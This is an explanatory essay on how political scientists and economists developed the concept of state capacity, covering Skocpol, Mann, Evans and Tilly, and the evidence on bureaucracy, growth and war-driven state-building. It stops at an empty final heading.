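# Origins of the concept of state capacity in political science and economics

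## Why did scholars begin to study what states are able to do?

State capacity is a state's ability to implement its official goals, especially against opposition or in difficult conditions. A state lacks capacity when, for example, its parliament passes an income tax that officials cannot collect, or promises every district a school but finds teachers only for districts near the capital. Historical sociologists and political scientists gave the idea its present form in the late 1970s and the 1980s, in works that *The State of State Capacity* (Cingolani, 2013) describes as a fairly small group. Economists took it up later.

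The word "state" here means more than the government of the day. Max Weber, the German sociologist on whom most of these works draw, defined the state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. Morgan and Orloff, in *The Many Hands of the State*, call this a serviceable starting point but complain that some scholars who use it keep the force and leave out the legitimacy. For research purposes, a state is the set of central administrative, legal, tax-raising and coercive organisations that claim binding authority over a territory. These organisations, such as the tax office, the courts and the army, keep their files and habits when ministers leave office after an election. Civil society, in this literature, means the groups whose power base lies outside the state, such as classes, firms, churches and associations.

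A Weberian bureaucracy, named after Weber, employs salaried career officials, recruits them on merit and binds them by rules. The usual contrast is with patronage, where a ruler or party gives posts to supporters and takes the posts back when loyalties change.

### Politics without the state

For about twenty years after the Second World War, American social scientists mostly avoided the word "state". Gabriel Almond and David Easton, leading political scientists of the 1950s, replaced it with "political system" because nobody agreed on what "state" referred to and because it left out parties, interest groups and the mass media. Mitchell (1991), in *The Limits of the State*, finds a further reason in the Cold War. In 1955 a research committee under Almond argued that studying the formal framework of government was too narrow an approach for Western Europe, since the problems of civic loyalty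 lay largely outside that framework. The committee was expressly thinking of the French Communist Party's supporters, and this concern would naturally lead scholars to study attitudes and social groups.

In *Bringing the State Back In* (1985), the American sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that the dominant schools all explained politics through forces in society. Pluralists treated government as an arena in which organised interests compete, with policy reflecting which of them won. Their own fieldwork did not fit this view well. In the classic studies of New Haven, they documented at length how Mayor Richard Lee pushed urban renewal on his own initiative, but they did not explain why certain mayors could use federal money in this way.

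Broadstreet's *The Study of the State*, a short history of the field, explains that structural functionalists, who worked on a larger scale, saw society as a body whose organs were institutions that turned demands into decisions. If every society must perform the same functions, it hardly matters whether a country has a professional civil service. But when structural functionalists studied European history, they kept finding struggles over state-building instead of the gradual specialisation of roles that their theory predicted.

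Neo-Marxists wrote at great length about the state from the mid-1960s onwards. They disagreed over whether it was an instrument of the ruling class, a guarantor of capitalist production or an arena for class conflict. Nicos Poulantzas, one of the most prominent, argued that the state had "relative autonomy" from capitalists. But he treated this autonomy as a necessary feature of every capitalist state, whatever the ties between officials and owners, so it could not explain why some of these states achieve what others cannot.

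Some earlier scholars outside these schools had also studied the state. Around 1900, the German historian Otto Hintze argued that rivalry between states shaped their structure. J. P. Nettl's 1968 essay "The State as a Conceptual Variable" treated "stateness" as a matter of degree. Nettl argued that continental Europeans locate sovereignty in a central administration, the British in the parties in Parliament, and Americans in the law and the Constitution.

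Three changes help explain why scholars returned to the subject when they did. Public spending had grown in all the rich democracies, and dozens of former colonies had become states without turning into copies of Western ones. Skocpol puts most weight on the third change, which is that by the mid-1970s Britain and the United States were struggling against foreign competition and began to look like two states among many. Earlier, when first Britain and then the United States had looked like every country's future, economic change had seemed to arise from society on its own. This explanation is plausible but hard to test.

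### Autonomy and capacity

Skocpol's chapter opened *Bringing the State Back In*, a volume she edited with Peter Evans and Dietrich Rueschemeyer that also contained Charles Tilly's essay on war and state-making. The chapter mostly reviews other people's case studies, and she disclaimed any new general theory. Its lasting contribution was two definitions. State autonomy is a state's ability to form goals that do not simply reflect the demands of social groups, and state capacity is its ability to implement official goals, wherever these came from.

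Skocpol argues that a state's autonomous goals usually come from coherent bodies of career officials with few ties to the dominant economic interests, often in a crisis. Her more dramatic examples are military, such as the officers who took power in Peru in 1968 with a programme they had formed at schools that taught economic planning along with counterinsurgency. For less dramatic examples, she draws on Hugh Heclo's history of pensions and unemployment insurance in Britain and Sweden. Civil servants there contributed more to these policies than parties or interest groups did, as they tried to correct what they saw as the failures of earlier policy.

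Skocpol thought state autonomy depended partly on the organisation behind the officials. The political scientist Eric Nordlinger had defined autonomy by officials' preferences alone, so that they acted autonomously whenever they were not deliberately giving in to outside demands. Skocpol objected that any official could then be autonomous at any time, however the state was organised. She also thought that autonomous policy could be stupid, and that it would regularly serve to protect the position of the officials who made it.

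A state that can set its own goals may not be able to achieve them. Alfred Stepan found that Peru's officers, who set their own goals, achieved them in some sectors but not in others. A competent agency may also carry out goals that a powerful lobby has pressed on it. The ability to set goals and the ability to achieve them are still linked, since officials tend to attempt what looks feasible with the means they have. But states attempt more than they can do often enough that Skocpol wanted capacity studied in its own right.

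### What capacity depends on

She begins with control of territory. A state cannot implement policies in a region that its army and administration do not control. Rulers who are still fighting for that control can, at best, carry out policies that help them fight.

What a state can do also depends on having loyal and skilled officials. A state is best placed when elite universities supply a steady flow of graduates, many with technical training, and official careers are prestigious enough to keep ambitious people from leaving for private firms. Skocpol thinks a country that has not arranged this by the start of its industrial era will find it hard to change course later.

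What a state can do also depends on how much money it has, where the money comes from, and how freely it can spend it. A state that relies on export taxes loses revenue when the world price of its product falls. One that borrows from foreign banks or aid agencies may have to accept their preference for private investment. Oil income frees rulers from depending on the people they would otherwise have to tax, but it also leaves them exposed in a crisis because they have made few bargains with anyone. Even plentiful revenue is of limited use if the law earmarks it for fixed purposes. Some states can direct credit to a chosen firm or industry, while others can only spend by broad category.

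Skocpol argues that the best single indicator of a state's capacity is its means of raising and spending money. She reasons that a state can use money to create agencies, hire staff, buy political support, subsidise firms and fund social programmes, so its finances show both what it can do now and what it could soon build. She does not test this claim, and her own best case fits it badly.

What a state can do in a particular field depends not only on its general resources but also on its policy instruments, the specific mechanisms its officials can use. In studies that Peter Katzenstein edited in 1978, the French and Japanese states had tools for acting on single industries, whereas the British and American states had to work through fiscal and monetary policy for the whole economy. Such tools develop over a country's long history, so ministers cannot create them at short notice.

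A state's capacity also depends on the groups it deals with. Stepan compared the Peruvian regime's dealings with foreign investors in sugar, oil and manufacturing. For each sector, he weighed the state's commitment, technical skill, ability to monitor and investment funds against what the companies stood to gain from staying. Skocpol calls this approach relational. It recognises that social groups can help the state as well as obstruct it. For example, a plan to reorganise an industry may succeed because the firms belong to disciplined associations willing to cooperate.

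Capacity is therefore likely to be uneven. Skocpol quotes Stephen Krasner's observation that a state might build an efficient transport network and be unable to reform its medical system. The United States could intervene forcefully in Latin America while lacking the planning bodies to redistribute costs at home. Skocpol wanted researchers to study capacity one policy area at a time, and to base any overall judgement of a state on those studies. Much later work judged states overall without first studying each area. Morgan and Orloff find the labels "strong" and "weak" too vague to show how states govern. Their example is the United States, which lacked the central bureaucracy of the textbook strong state but still conquered a continent, upheld slavery and fought two world wars.

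### Farms and factories in 1933

Skocpol and Finegold (1982), in *State Capacity and Economic Intervention in the Early New Deal*, an early work to use the term in its title, compared two laws from the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression. Congress passed them within weeks of each other in the spring of 1933. One set up the National Recovery Administration to regulate industry, and the other set up the Agricultural Adjustment Administration to raise farm prices. Both laws gave the executive sweeping powers and required it to build a new agency very quickly.

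Pluralists would have expected the industrialists to do better than the farmers because they were far better organised, and Marxists would have expected the same because they were capitalists. The industrialists did get the law they wanted. Within months the recovery agency was on its way to establishing more than 500 industrial codes covering about 96 per cent of American industry. But the government had no officials with experience of regulating industry and little information of its own. It recruited administrators from business, sometimes from the industries they were to bargain with, and relied on trade associations to run the codes. Labour had representatives on fewer than one in ten of the code authorities. Firms then brought their disputes to the agency, which lacked the independent authority to settle them. Codes overlapped and orders conflicted. When the Supreme Court struck the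 scheme down in May 1935, Congress did not replace it, and the industrialists were left facing stronger unions.

The farm agency started with worse internal divisions. Its first head, George Peek, wanted to fix prices and sell surpluses abroad, while the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, wanted to pay farmers to grow less. Wallace's side won, and it could carry out its plan because the agency was part of the Department of Agriculture. The department's Bureau of Agricultural Economics had years of crop and livestock records, which planners needed to calculate how much each farmer should cut. The federally supervised Extension Service already had staff in the countryside who could organise local committees. For decades the department had hired from agricultural colleges funded by federal land grants, and its staff shared a training and a sense of purpose. When the Court struck down the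 farm law too, in 1936, the planners had a substitute ready, and Congress passed it.

Skocpol and Finegold called the department "an island of state strength in an ocean of weakness". Their evidence has the merit that the capacity they describe existed before 1933, so they did not have to infer it from the agency's success. The comparison is weaker as a controlled test. Farming follows an annual cycle, which leaves fewer decisions to regulate. The two scholars reply that it also involves millions of separate producers, but whether these differences cancel out is a matter of judgement. Success here means that the programme survived and did its administrative job. Farm prices rose relative to industrial ones, but observers doubted that either agency did much for national recovery.

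This case fits poorly with the claim about finance. Between 1915 and 1930, spending grew by about 400 per cent at both the Department of Commerce, the natural department to run industrial policy, and the Department of Agriculture, which remained nearly twice as large. Commerce put much of its growth into export promotion and cooperation with trade associations, and the secretary's own office shrank during the 1920s. Agriculture had built up a research staff and a central office that grew with the department. Budgets alone would not have shown this difference. In 1982, capacity meant mainly that a government had knowledgeable administrators of its own, and finance came first only in the 1985 chapter.

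The American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby of commercial farmers, then expanded alongside the local committees that ran the production controls. According to Skocpol, it had enough leverage after 1936 to dominate farm policy, and it helped defeat later plans, especially those that would have shifted power or income to poorer farmers and labourers. Officials had used their autonomy to build up a group that later took most of it away. The programmes continued, so the department kept much of its capacity but lost much of its freedom to decide how to use it.

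### Had the state ever been away?

Almond (1988), whose school was among the accused, rejected in *The Return to the State* both the claim that the older literatures had reduced politics to society and the claim that the new approach offered a better model. He maintained that the earlier work had studied how society and government influenced each other, but he conceded that political scientists had neglected administrative and institutional history. He has a point about the discipline's record, and Skocpol's own footnotes list exceptions, including Samuel Huntington's 1968 book on political order. But his concession covers a good part of what she was asking for, since nobody can explain the fate of the two agencies of 1933 without the administrative history of two departments.

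Mitchell raises a more basic objection, doubting that anyone can say where the state ends. He argues that writers who treat the state as an actor get a clear boundary by reducing it to a few decision-makers. Krasner's American state, for instance, consists mainly of the White House and the State Department. In her 1979 book on revolutions, Skocpol attributed the French crisis to the monarchy's eagerness for war. She then described an administration whose offices were private property, so that nobody in the provinces could separate the power of the state from that of the landed class.

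Mitchell's example is Aramco, the consortium of American companies that held the rights to Saudi oil. After the Second World War, the Saudis demanded that their royalty rise from 12 to 50 per cent of profits. The State Department helped the companies treat the payment as a foreign tax, which they could subtract from the tax they owed at home, so American taxpayers bore the increase. Both sides benefited from Aramco's status as a private company. Mitchell concludes that the line between state and society has real effects, but that people produce it through law, frontiers, uniforms and office routine, and that it does not mark the edge of a separate object.

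In her chapter, Skocpol warned against replacing explanations from society with explanations from the state alone, and she located the sources of political action where the two meet. With this relational view, the idea of capacity holds up fairly well even when the boundary between state and society is unclear. A researcher can find out whether farmers reduced their acreage without first deciding whether a committee of farmers that administered a federal programme belonged to the state.

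Skocpol and Finegold's claim that the state acted autonomously is easier to dispute. Their best evidence is that the economist Milburn Wilson had failed to persuade the farm organisations to accept production controls before 1933, so the policy cannot have been a simple response to those organisations' demands. But Wilson belonged to a circle of experts who moved between the colleges and the department. Whether the policy was the state's own depends on whether that whole circle counts as part of the state. If the colleges belong to civil society, the policy was the project of a well-placed profession.

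## How can a state be strong without dominating its society?

Skocpol separated a state's ability to form its own goals from its ability to achieve them. A year earlier, the British sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, had distinguished two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's leaders may take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in civil society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate civil society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann told Adereth, in *An interview with Michael Mann*, that this was probably his most cited idea.

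Despotic power is easiest to see in the emperors of China and Rome, who could have a subject killed on a whim. Mann compares such rulers to a storybook queen shouting "off with his head". He points out that the order works only if the person is at hand, so subjects who lived far from the palace were fairly safe.

Income tax illustrates infrastructural power. A modern state can tax wages at source by having the employer deduct the tax before paying the worker. It does not need the consent of the worker or the worker's relatives and neighbours. According to Mann, no state could do this before about 1850.

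Distance severely limited earlier states. Mann uses histories of military supply to estimate that an army in the Near Eastern empires before Alexander the Great could march at most 60 to 75 miles unsupported. Alexander and the Romans may have extended this to nearly 100 miles, and nobody did better until European farming became much more productive in the eighteenth century. To go further, a commander usually had to negotiate with local allies for supplies. Governing a distant province day to day without the main army was harder still. An emperor could send an expedition to punish a province that withheld tribute, but he had to leave its ordinary government to local notables.

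### Four kinds of state

Mann treats the two powers as separate dimensions, and combines them to get four ideal types. No real state fits its type exactly.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| High despotic power | Imperial: Akkad, Egypt, Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

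A feudal king governed largely through magnates, clergy and towns, which provided services by contract and kept control of those services. Mann estimates that even the strongest European state of the twelfth century absorbed less than 2 per cent of national product. It could call out at most 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only thirty days. An imperial ruler had his own agents but still needed other powerful groups to reach most of the population. In an authoritarian state, rival groups cannot escape the state's reach, so they compete for direct control of the state.

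Mann hesitated to call the democracies "bureaucratic", but he chose the word because a bureaucracy is highly organised and cannot set its own goals. Elected politicians depend on voters and financial backers, and they do not openly kill their opponents or seize their property. Yet these states hold a mass of information on everyone, pay much of the population's income through pensions, allowances and public jobs, and can enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day. Mann thought that Westerners who complained about the state's growing power were noticing its reach, since its despotic power was, if anything, still declining.

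The democracies are despotically weak mainly in relation to dominant groups such as the owners of capital. Mann concedes that a state which makes more binding rules is also more likely to act despotically towards individuals and marginal minorities. An official may, for example, refuse someone a benefit, or even citizenship, behind closed doors. Despotic power also varies by field. In the interview with Adereth, Mann said that state elites remain fairly free to make foreign policy but are much less free at home.

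Despotic and infrastructural power may work against each other. Mann notes that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society as fully in the Second World War as Britain did, and suggests that both probably gave up some infrastructural power for despotic power. If he is right, a government can sometimes get more done because it has to negotiate. But he offers no figures for the comparison, and Britain differed from the other two in many other ways.

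### A state without tools of its own

Over the long run, infrastructural power has grown, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no clear trend. Mann attributes the growth to techniques such as writing, coinage, standard weights and faster transport, none of which belongs especially to the state. In Mesopotamia, scribes at the temple storehouses of city-states developed writing to record who owned what and who owed what to the community. For a long time officials controlled writing, and it helped despotic rulers. By about 1000 BC, when simpler alphabetic scripts were spreading, its main pioneers were traders, village priests and loosely organised peoples such as the Phoenicians and the Greeks. Writing now strengthened groups that could rival the empires. Techniques have also passed from private groups to the state. The Soviet state, for example, adopted accounting and surveillance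 methods that capitalist firms had pioneered.

If a state has no special technique, its autonomy must have some other source. Mann argues that it comes from something only the state has, a central organisation with authority over a bounded territory. Two more familiar explanations are that complex societies need someone to make binding rules, and that a state with many functions can play off the groups that depend on it. But any ruthless committee chair has these advantages too. Other groups lack the state's territorial authority. General Motors controls the assembly of cars and some of its workers' life chances, but it does not rule the land around Detroit. Churches and ideological movements spread across borders. When such groups want order, defence or a common currency throughout a territory, they entrust resources to a central body. They then find it hard to take these resources back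 because they are not organised to do the state's job.

Mann therefore hypothesises that infrastructural power comes from the usefulness, at a given time and place, of forms of territorial centralisation that groups in civil society cannot provide for themselves. For example, war, the redistribution of goods between regions, and a late-industrialising country's wish to catch up can all make centralisation useful. He also hypothesises that despotic power comes from those groups' inability to control the centralised organisation once it exists.

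The second hypothesis helps explain why despotism has been so unstable. Emperors rewarded their lieutenants with land and offices, which the lieutenants gradually turned into private property. Through its own agents, the state thus lost resources to civil society, where new groups could use them against it. In early modern Europe, property owners wanted military protection abroad and more elaborate property law. States that provided these gained regular taxes and permanent administrations. But the owners also grew stronger, and in the long run they defeated most attempts at absolute rule.

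The hypothesis about usefulness is harder to test. Mann can show that centralised states performed useful services, but he has no separate measure of how useful a centre was before it grew. He also says that the main groups in civil society "freely conferred" these powers on the state, even where the state was built on conquest. The conqueror's own landowners and soldiers may have done so, but the people they conquered cannot have.

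### What does infrastructural power consist of?

Scholars who applied Mann's concept used it in different senses. Soifer (2008), in *State Infrastructural Power*, finds three of them in Mann's own definitions. Some researchers mean the capabilities of the central state, which they may measure by its resources. Others mean its territorial reach, such as whether it has police and schools in remote provinces. Still others mean the state's effects on society, such as whether children in those schools come to see themselves as members of the nation.

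A state can look strong in one sense and weak in another. A government with plenty of oil money may have few officials outside the capital, and a village may have a state school whose lessons the villagers ignore. Soifer cites two studies of Mexico's attempt to reshape society through schooling. Mary Kay Vaughan looked at how teachers dealt with local communities, while Matthias vom Hau examined their dealings with the education ministry and found that the state achieved some of its aims more fully than Vaughan's account suggests.

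Soifer proposes that infrastructural power requires capabilities, reach and effects. If researchers could measure these numerically, they would multiply the three, so a state that completely lacked one would have no infrastructural power. He admits that effects do not fit well with the other two, because researchers can observe them only after the state has acted. Anyone who counts effects as part of a state's power therefore cannot use that power to explain them. For explaining policy, it seems better to define the power as capabilities and reach, and to treat effects as the outcome to be explained.

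Mann (2008) replied in the same volume of the journal with *Infrastructural Power Revisited*, drawing on studies of Nazi Germany, colonial India, Nigeria and other African states. By then he had also described infrastructural power as power "through" society, in contrast to despotic power "over" it. This description makes the state's relations with other groups part of the concept, so counting a state's officials or revenue measures only part of its infrastructural power.

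More recent work relates infrastructural power to rivalry between countries. Linda Weiss and Elizabeth Thurbon, writing for Progress in Political Economy, argue that the United States is letting its infrastructural power erode, and that if this continues, the profits of American companies will not preserve the country's pre-eminence. *Infrastructural Power and the State in the Age of Geoeconomic Competition* (2026), published online in the *European Journal of Social Theory* in June, argues for re-evaluating the concept as a whole. Mann's definition refers to what a state can do within its own territory. In 1984, he left open whether multinational companies were already loosening states' hold on economic life.

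### Close to business, but not captured by it

Mann's bureaucratic state carries out what other groups decide. In the 1970s and 1980s, many governments in poorer countries were instead trying to create industries that local business was not yet ready to build. Many economists expected this to fail because officials would use permits and subsidies to enrich themselves and their friends. The American sociologist Peter Evans, one of Skocpol's co-editors, replied that the outcome depends on how the state is organised. He set out this argument in a 1989 article and developed it in his book *Embedded Autonomy* (1995).

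Evans started from Weber's account of bureaucracy. Officials who win their posts on merit and expect a long career have reason to care about their agency's goals and reputation. They can pursue a policy for years and turn down favours. But if they are cut off from business, they do not know which firms could master a new technology, what it would cost or why a programme is failing. They also depend on private managers to make the investments their policies call for.

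Close ties to business solve the problem of information, but if officials owe their posts to particular businessmen, or deal with them one at a time as friends, each firm will ask for protection from competition and no official will be able to refuse. Evans therefore argued that a state needs both a coherent, merit-based bureaucracy and dense working ties to business, a combination he called embedded autonomy. Officials learn through these ties what is feasible, and the coherence of the bureaucracy allows them to withdraw support from a firm that does not deliver.

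Evans used Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko as his example of a predatory state. Mobutu and his circle took the country's mineral wealth for themselves, and lower officials sold whatever their posts allowed them to. Civil society had little control over them, but this freedom did not help the state pursue any common goal. Evans concluded that Zaire suffered from too little bureaucracy in Weber's sense. In Mann's terms, its rulers had great despotic power but very little infrastructural power.

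Korea was his main developmental case. After the coup of 1961, Park Chung-hee's government made much more use of competitive examinations, which the previous regime had largely bypassed. Its officials worked closely with the chaebol, a few family-owned conglomerates, and controlled much of the credit these firms needed.

Evans placed Brazil and India in between. Brazilian presidents appointed people to thousands of posts, and officials often moved when their patrons did. A few agencies, such as the national development bank, were highly competent, but ties to business tended to run through individuals. India had more autonomy than embeddedness. Its elite civil service had a very demanding entrance examination, but its members were generalists who changed posts often, and they and the country's businessmen distrusted each other.

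### Building a computer industry

Evans tested the argument on the computer industries of Brazil, India and Korea in the 1970s and 1980s. He distinguished four roles a state can play in an industry. As a custodian, it mainly makes and enforces rules. As a demiurge, it produces goods itself, because officials doubt that private firms can. In midwifery, it helps new firms start or persuades existing ones to enter a new field, for instance by keeping imports out. In husbandry, it helps established firms keep up with foreign competitors, for example by sharing the cost of research.

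Indian officials relied heavily on state production and regulation. A state-owned company was to build the country's computers, while the Department of Electronics decided what private firms could make or import. Private producers grew quickly once the government relaxed these controls. In Brazil, nationalist engineers and officials reserved the market for small computers for local firms. New companies appeared, but the policy's supporters had few allies among the big industrialists and faced opponents elsewhere in the government.

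Korean officials helped firms enter new industries (midwifery) and then supported them as they developed (husbandry). The Ministry of Communications and its research institute developed a digital telephone exchange with the chaebol, which could then count on the state as a customer. Korean firms later became major exporters of electronics, including memory chips.

This comparison supports Evans but does not isolate the effect of the state. The chaebol were already large manufacturers of consumer electronics with experience of exporting, so they might have done better than Brazilian or Indian firms under any policy. The difference in results was also one of degree, since Brazil and India both ended the 1980s with local computer firms and skilled engineers that they would probably not have had without state support.

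By then, local producers that had grown up behind import barriers had formed alliances with foreign companies such as IBM and lost interest in the barriers. The chaebol could raise money without the government's help and outbid it for talented graduates. Evans concluded that embedded autonomy tends to undermine itself, because successful policies strengthen firms, which then have less need of the officials who helped them. The American farm programmes of the 1930s had a similar result when they built up the Farm Bureau.

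Evans thought the arrangement might last longer if the state also had ties to other groups, such as workers. He pointed to Austria, and to the Indian state of Kerala, where organised workers and tenants had pushed the government into land reform and social services. Korea is a more limited example of a state that is strong without dominating its society. Park's state had embedded autonomy towards business and negotiated with the owners of large companies, but it was also a military-backed dictatorship that repressed trade unions and had a good deal of despotic power over everyone else.

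### A test on 35 countries

Case studies of successful countries cannot show whether good bureaucracies generally accompany growth. In *Bureaucracy and Growth*, Evans and Rauch (1999) therefore collected data on 35 developing countries for 1970 to 1990. Between 1993 and 1996, they questioned 126 experts, usually at least three per country, about the agencies with the most influence on economic policy.

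Most of the ten questions Evans and Rauch asked experts about these agencies concerned recruitment and careers: what share of senior officials had entered by examination, how long they stayed, how far they could expect to rise, and how their pay compared with that of private managers. None concerned how good the agencies were. Evans and Rauch averaged the experts' answers for each country, sorted the averages into two or three categories per question, and added up the results. On this "Weberianness" scale, Singapore scored 13.5, Korea 13, India 10, Brazil 7.6, Zaire 4 and Kenya 1.

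Countries with higher scores grew faster. Among countries with similar income and schooling in 1965, Evans and Rauch found that each extra point was associated with about 16 percentage points more growth in income per head over the twenty years, about the same as an extra year of average schooling. Higher scores were also associated with more investment. The scores had almost no correlation with initial income, so it is unlikely that they simply reflected which countries were already richer.

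Much of the result depends on East Asia. When Evans and Rauch controlled for whether a country was one of four East Asian economies (Hong Kong, Korea, Singapore and Taiwan), the estimated effect of the scale fell by more than half but remained statistically significant. It lost significance when they also controlled for being in Latin America or sub-Saharan Africa. They considered controlling for all three regions at once a very demanding test, since these contain more than half the sample. But with only 35 countries, it is hard to distinguish the effect of a good bureaucracy from that of something else the four East Asian economies had in common.

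Another weakness is that the experts gave their answers after the growth had happened, when they knew which countries had done well. Evans and Rauch reduced this problem by asking for descriptions, and the experts' comments suggested that the bureaucratic structures were older than the growth. However, one question was about how officials' pay had changed relative to private pay during the same two decades. A government in a shrinking economy may have to cut salaries, so poor growth could have caused a low score on this question.

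The scale also covers only half of Evans's theory, because none of the questions measures ties to business. Pakistan scored 11, the same as Hong Kong, and India scored nearly as high, yet both grew much more slowly. Evans would expect this of competent bureaucracies with weak ties to business, but the data cannot show whether weak ties were the reason. A companion paper, *Bureaucratic Structure and Bureaucratic Performance in Less Developed Countries* (Rauch and Evans 1999), examined which features of a bureaucracy go with better ratings from commercial risk-assessment firms. Recruitment on merit had the clearest association, while the evidence on pay and career stability was inconclusive.

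Agnes Cornell, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell later returned to the question in a paper with the same main title, *Bureaucracy and Growth*, using data on many more countries, with some series going back to 1789. They judged the earlier statistical evidence for a general effect "surprisingly thin". According to Lund University's summary, they found that previous comparisons between countries had vastly overstated the relationship. Any effect may be short-term and stronger in recent decades. These findings seriously weaken the claim that Weberian bureaucracy produces growth everywhere. They do less to weaken Evans's narrower claim about industrial policy, that a competent bureaucracy would achieve little without close ties to the firms it was trying to help.

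## How do states acquire capacity?

Evans compared bureaucracies that already existed. Skocpol thought a state's finances were the best indicator of what it could do, but she did not explain why some states had better finances than others. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Charles Tilly began his explanation with war. He compared European rulers to racketeers, who create a danger and then charge people for protection against it. Kings taxed their subjects to pay for defence against foreign armies, but they had often provoked those armies. A peasant might have more to fear from the king's tax collectors and soldiers than from foreign ones.

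Tilly took the economics of the protection racket from the historian Frederic Lane. If a prince can hold off his enemies and keep order at home for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes to do so, he keeps the remaining 25 million as tribute. A merchant may still profit from this arrangement if foreign competitors pay their own princes more for the same protection.

### From war to taxation

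In Tilly's account, states use organised violence for four activities. War making means eliminating or neutralising rivals outside their territory. State making, which he defines narrowly here, means doing the same to rivals inside it. Protection means acting against the enemies of their clients. In early modern Europe, these clients were mostly landlords, churchmen and the king's armed followers. Extraction means acquiring the resources for the other three activities, by anything from plunder to regular taxation.

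In Tilly's idealised sequence, a lord who had beaten his neighbours needed men, food and money to go on fighting. Local magnates wanted the same resources, so he had to defeat, disarm or buy them off. He also needed people to assess and collect taxes and keep accounts. Bankers and merchants lent him money in return for protection against their own rivals. When the war ended, he still had the tax officials and the debts. Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris in 1522 to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1715 the royal debt had reached about 3 billion francs, or some eighteen years' revenue.

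Taxes seldom fell back to their old level after a war, a pattern scholars call a ratchet effect. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income, almost three times the French level.

Tilly's general rule is that a costlier activity leaves a larger organisation behind, other things being equal. Brandenburg-Prussia had few people and little trade, but it built an immense bureaucracy to try to match the armies of much larger neighbours. England relied less on expensive land forces and had a great deal of trade. Its officials could tax that trade cheaply through customs and excise, so a fairly small administration could raise a lot of money. The rule therefore explains how large an administration becomes, which differs from how much it can do.

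These rulers were trying to defeat their competitors, and national states, with their tax offices and courts, were an unintended result. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which constrained later rulers. Resistance achieved most when part of the ruling class joined in, as the English gentry did against Charles I. Taxpayers in Tilly's account had less choice than the groups in Mann's account, which entrusted resources to a central state.

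Tilly admitted that his essay contained few illustrations and "no evidence worthy of the name". In his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, he included much more history and paid more attention to differences between states. Where there was little commerce, as in Russia and Prussia, rulers took men and supplies by force, usually with the help of landlords. In trading centres such as Venice and the Dutch Republic, they borrowed from merchants and hired soldiers. France and England combined the two methods, and other states eventually came to resemble them. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva therefore complains that scholars misread the book when they reduce it to "more war, more state".

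### Did war make states elsewhere?

Tilly claimed that war enlarged the successful states and forced them to tax more effectively. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim about size by matching 346 wars between European states with maps of their borders from 1490 to 1790. The chance that two randomly chosen places in Europe belonged to the same state rose from 9 to 23 per cent over this period. Large states gained more land than small ones, especially in wartime. Prussia grew mainly through war, but France gained slightly more territory in peace than in war. The results support Tilly's account of how borders changed, which other scholars had explained by trade, the Church or dynastic marriage, but they cannot show that war improved tax collection.

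The claim that war leads states to tax more finds little support in evidence from the nineteenth century. Between 1816 and 1913, 27 European and American states took part in 158 international wars and 93 civil wars. States that fought more raised more revenue, but this reflects lasting differences between countries and shared trends. After controlling for both, a war in the previous five years made no significant difference to central government revenue as a share of GDP.

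Very deadly wars were an exception. Every 100,000 battle deaths were associated with a later rise in revenue of about 0.8 per cent of GDP. But the average war killed fewer than 9,000 soldiers, and the association is not significant without the four deadliest wars, which include the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War. A likely reason most wars did not raise revenue is that modern armies made war between equals very dangerous, so the great powers mostly fought much weaker opponents and could pay for these wars with the money they already had. International wars raised taxes again in the twentieth century.

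Latin America is the most disputed case. In *Blood and Debt*, Centeno (1997) argued that war did not make states there because it came at the wrong point in their development. He held that war strengthens institutions only where rulers have already established their authority and have ties to social groups. In *The Peaceful Century*, a later summary of his research, he wrote that weak institutions and infrequent international war sustained each other.

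Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back in* (2021), replied that this picture fits the twentieth century better than the nineteenth, when Latin American wars were about as frequent as European ones and lasted longer. He thought scholars had overlooked the difference between winning and losing a war. Losing states in Latin America survived, while those in Europe often disappeared, so scholars cannot trace what happened to them afterwards.

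He compared changes between 1865 and 1913 in countries that lost a war with changes in the others, assuming that chance largely decided who won. After controlling for exports, army size and other differences, he reports that defeat cut revenue per head by about 20 per cent and railway networks by 391 miles. His most cautious estimates are only 2 per cent and 12 miles.

Paraguay is Schenoni's most dramatic example. Before it went to war with Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in the 1860s, its government owned about 90 per cent of the land and ran its own foundry and shipyard. After the defeat, rival families fought over what was left of the state and sold off the public land. The army shrank from a peak of 70,000 to 2,500, yet its pay still consumed a fifth of the budget. In Broadstreet's *How War Made the State*, Schenoni adds that Latin American governments relied more on inflation than on foreign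 loans to pay for their conflicts, which taxed the population as currencies lost value.

The statistical evidence that victory matters more than mobilisation is fragile, because the difference between winners and losers disappears under other reasonable specifications. Paraguay also lost much of its population, so it is hard to separate the political effects of defeat from those of the destruction.

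Africa is a test case for how states develop without such wars. In *War and the State in Africa* (1990), Herbst argued that African states lacked two benefits that war had brought to European states. War made leaders take the political risk of reforming taxes, and it made citizens more willing to pay, because funding only part of a war effort would be useless. African governments had agreed in 1963 to treat the colonial borders as fixed, and even very weak states survived.

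African governments drew on average 20.5 per cent of their revenue from tariffs, which they could collect at a few border posts, while industrial countries drew 1.3 per cent. Herbst did not think civil war could take the place of foreign war, because it sets parts of the state against each other. He did not think pressure from the International Monetary Fund could do so either, because the Fund cannot make a state disappear. But African states were also poor and newly independent, with large peasant economies. Herbst thought these problems could not fully explain their weak finances, but a comparison with Europe cannot separate the effects of these problems from those of the absence of war.

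Tilly had not expected new states to repeat the European sequence. Many received weapons, training and secure borders from abroad, so their armies grew powerful without the long struggles over taxes that had forced European rulers to make concessions.

### Capacity as an investment

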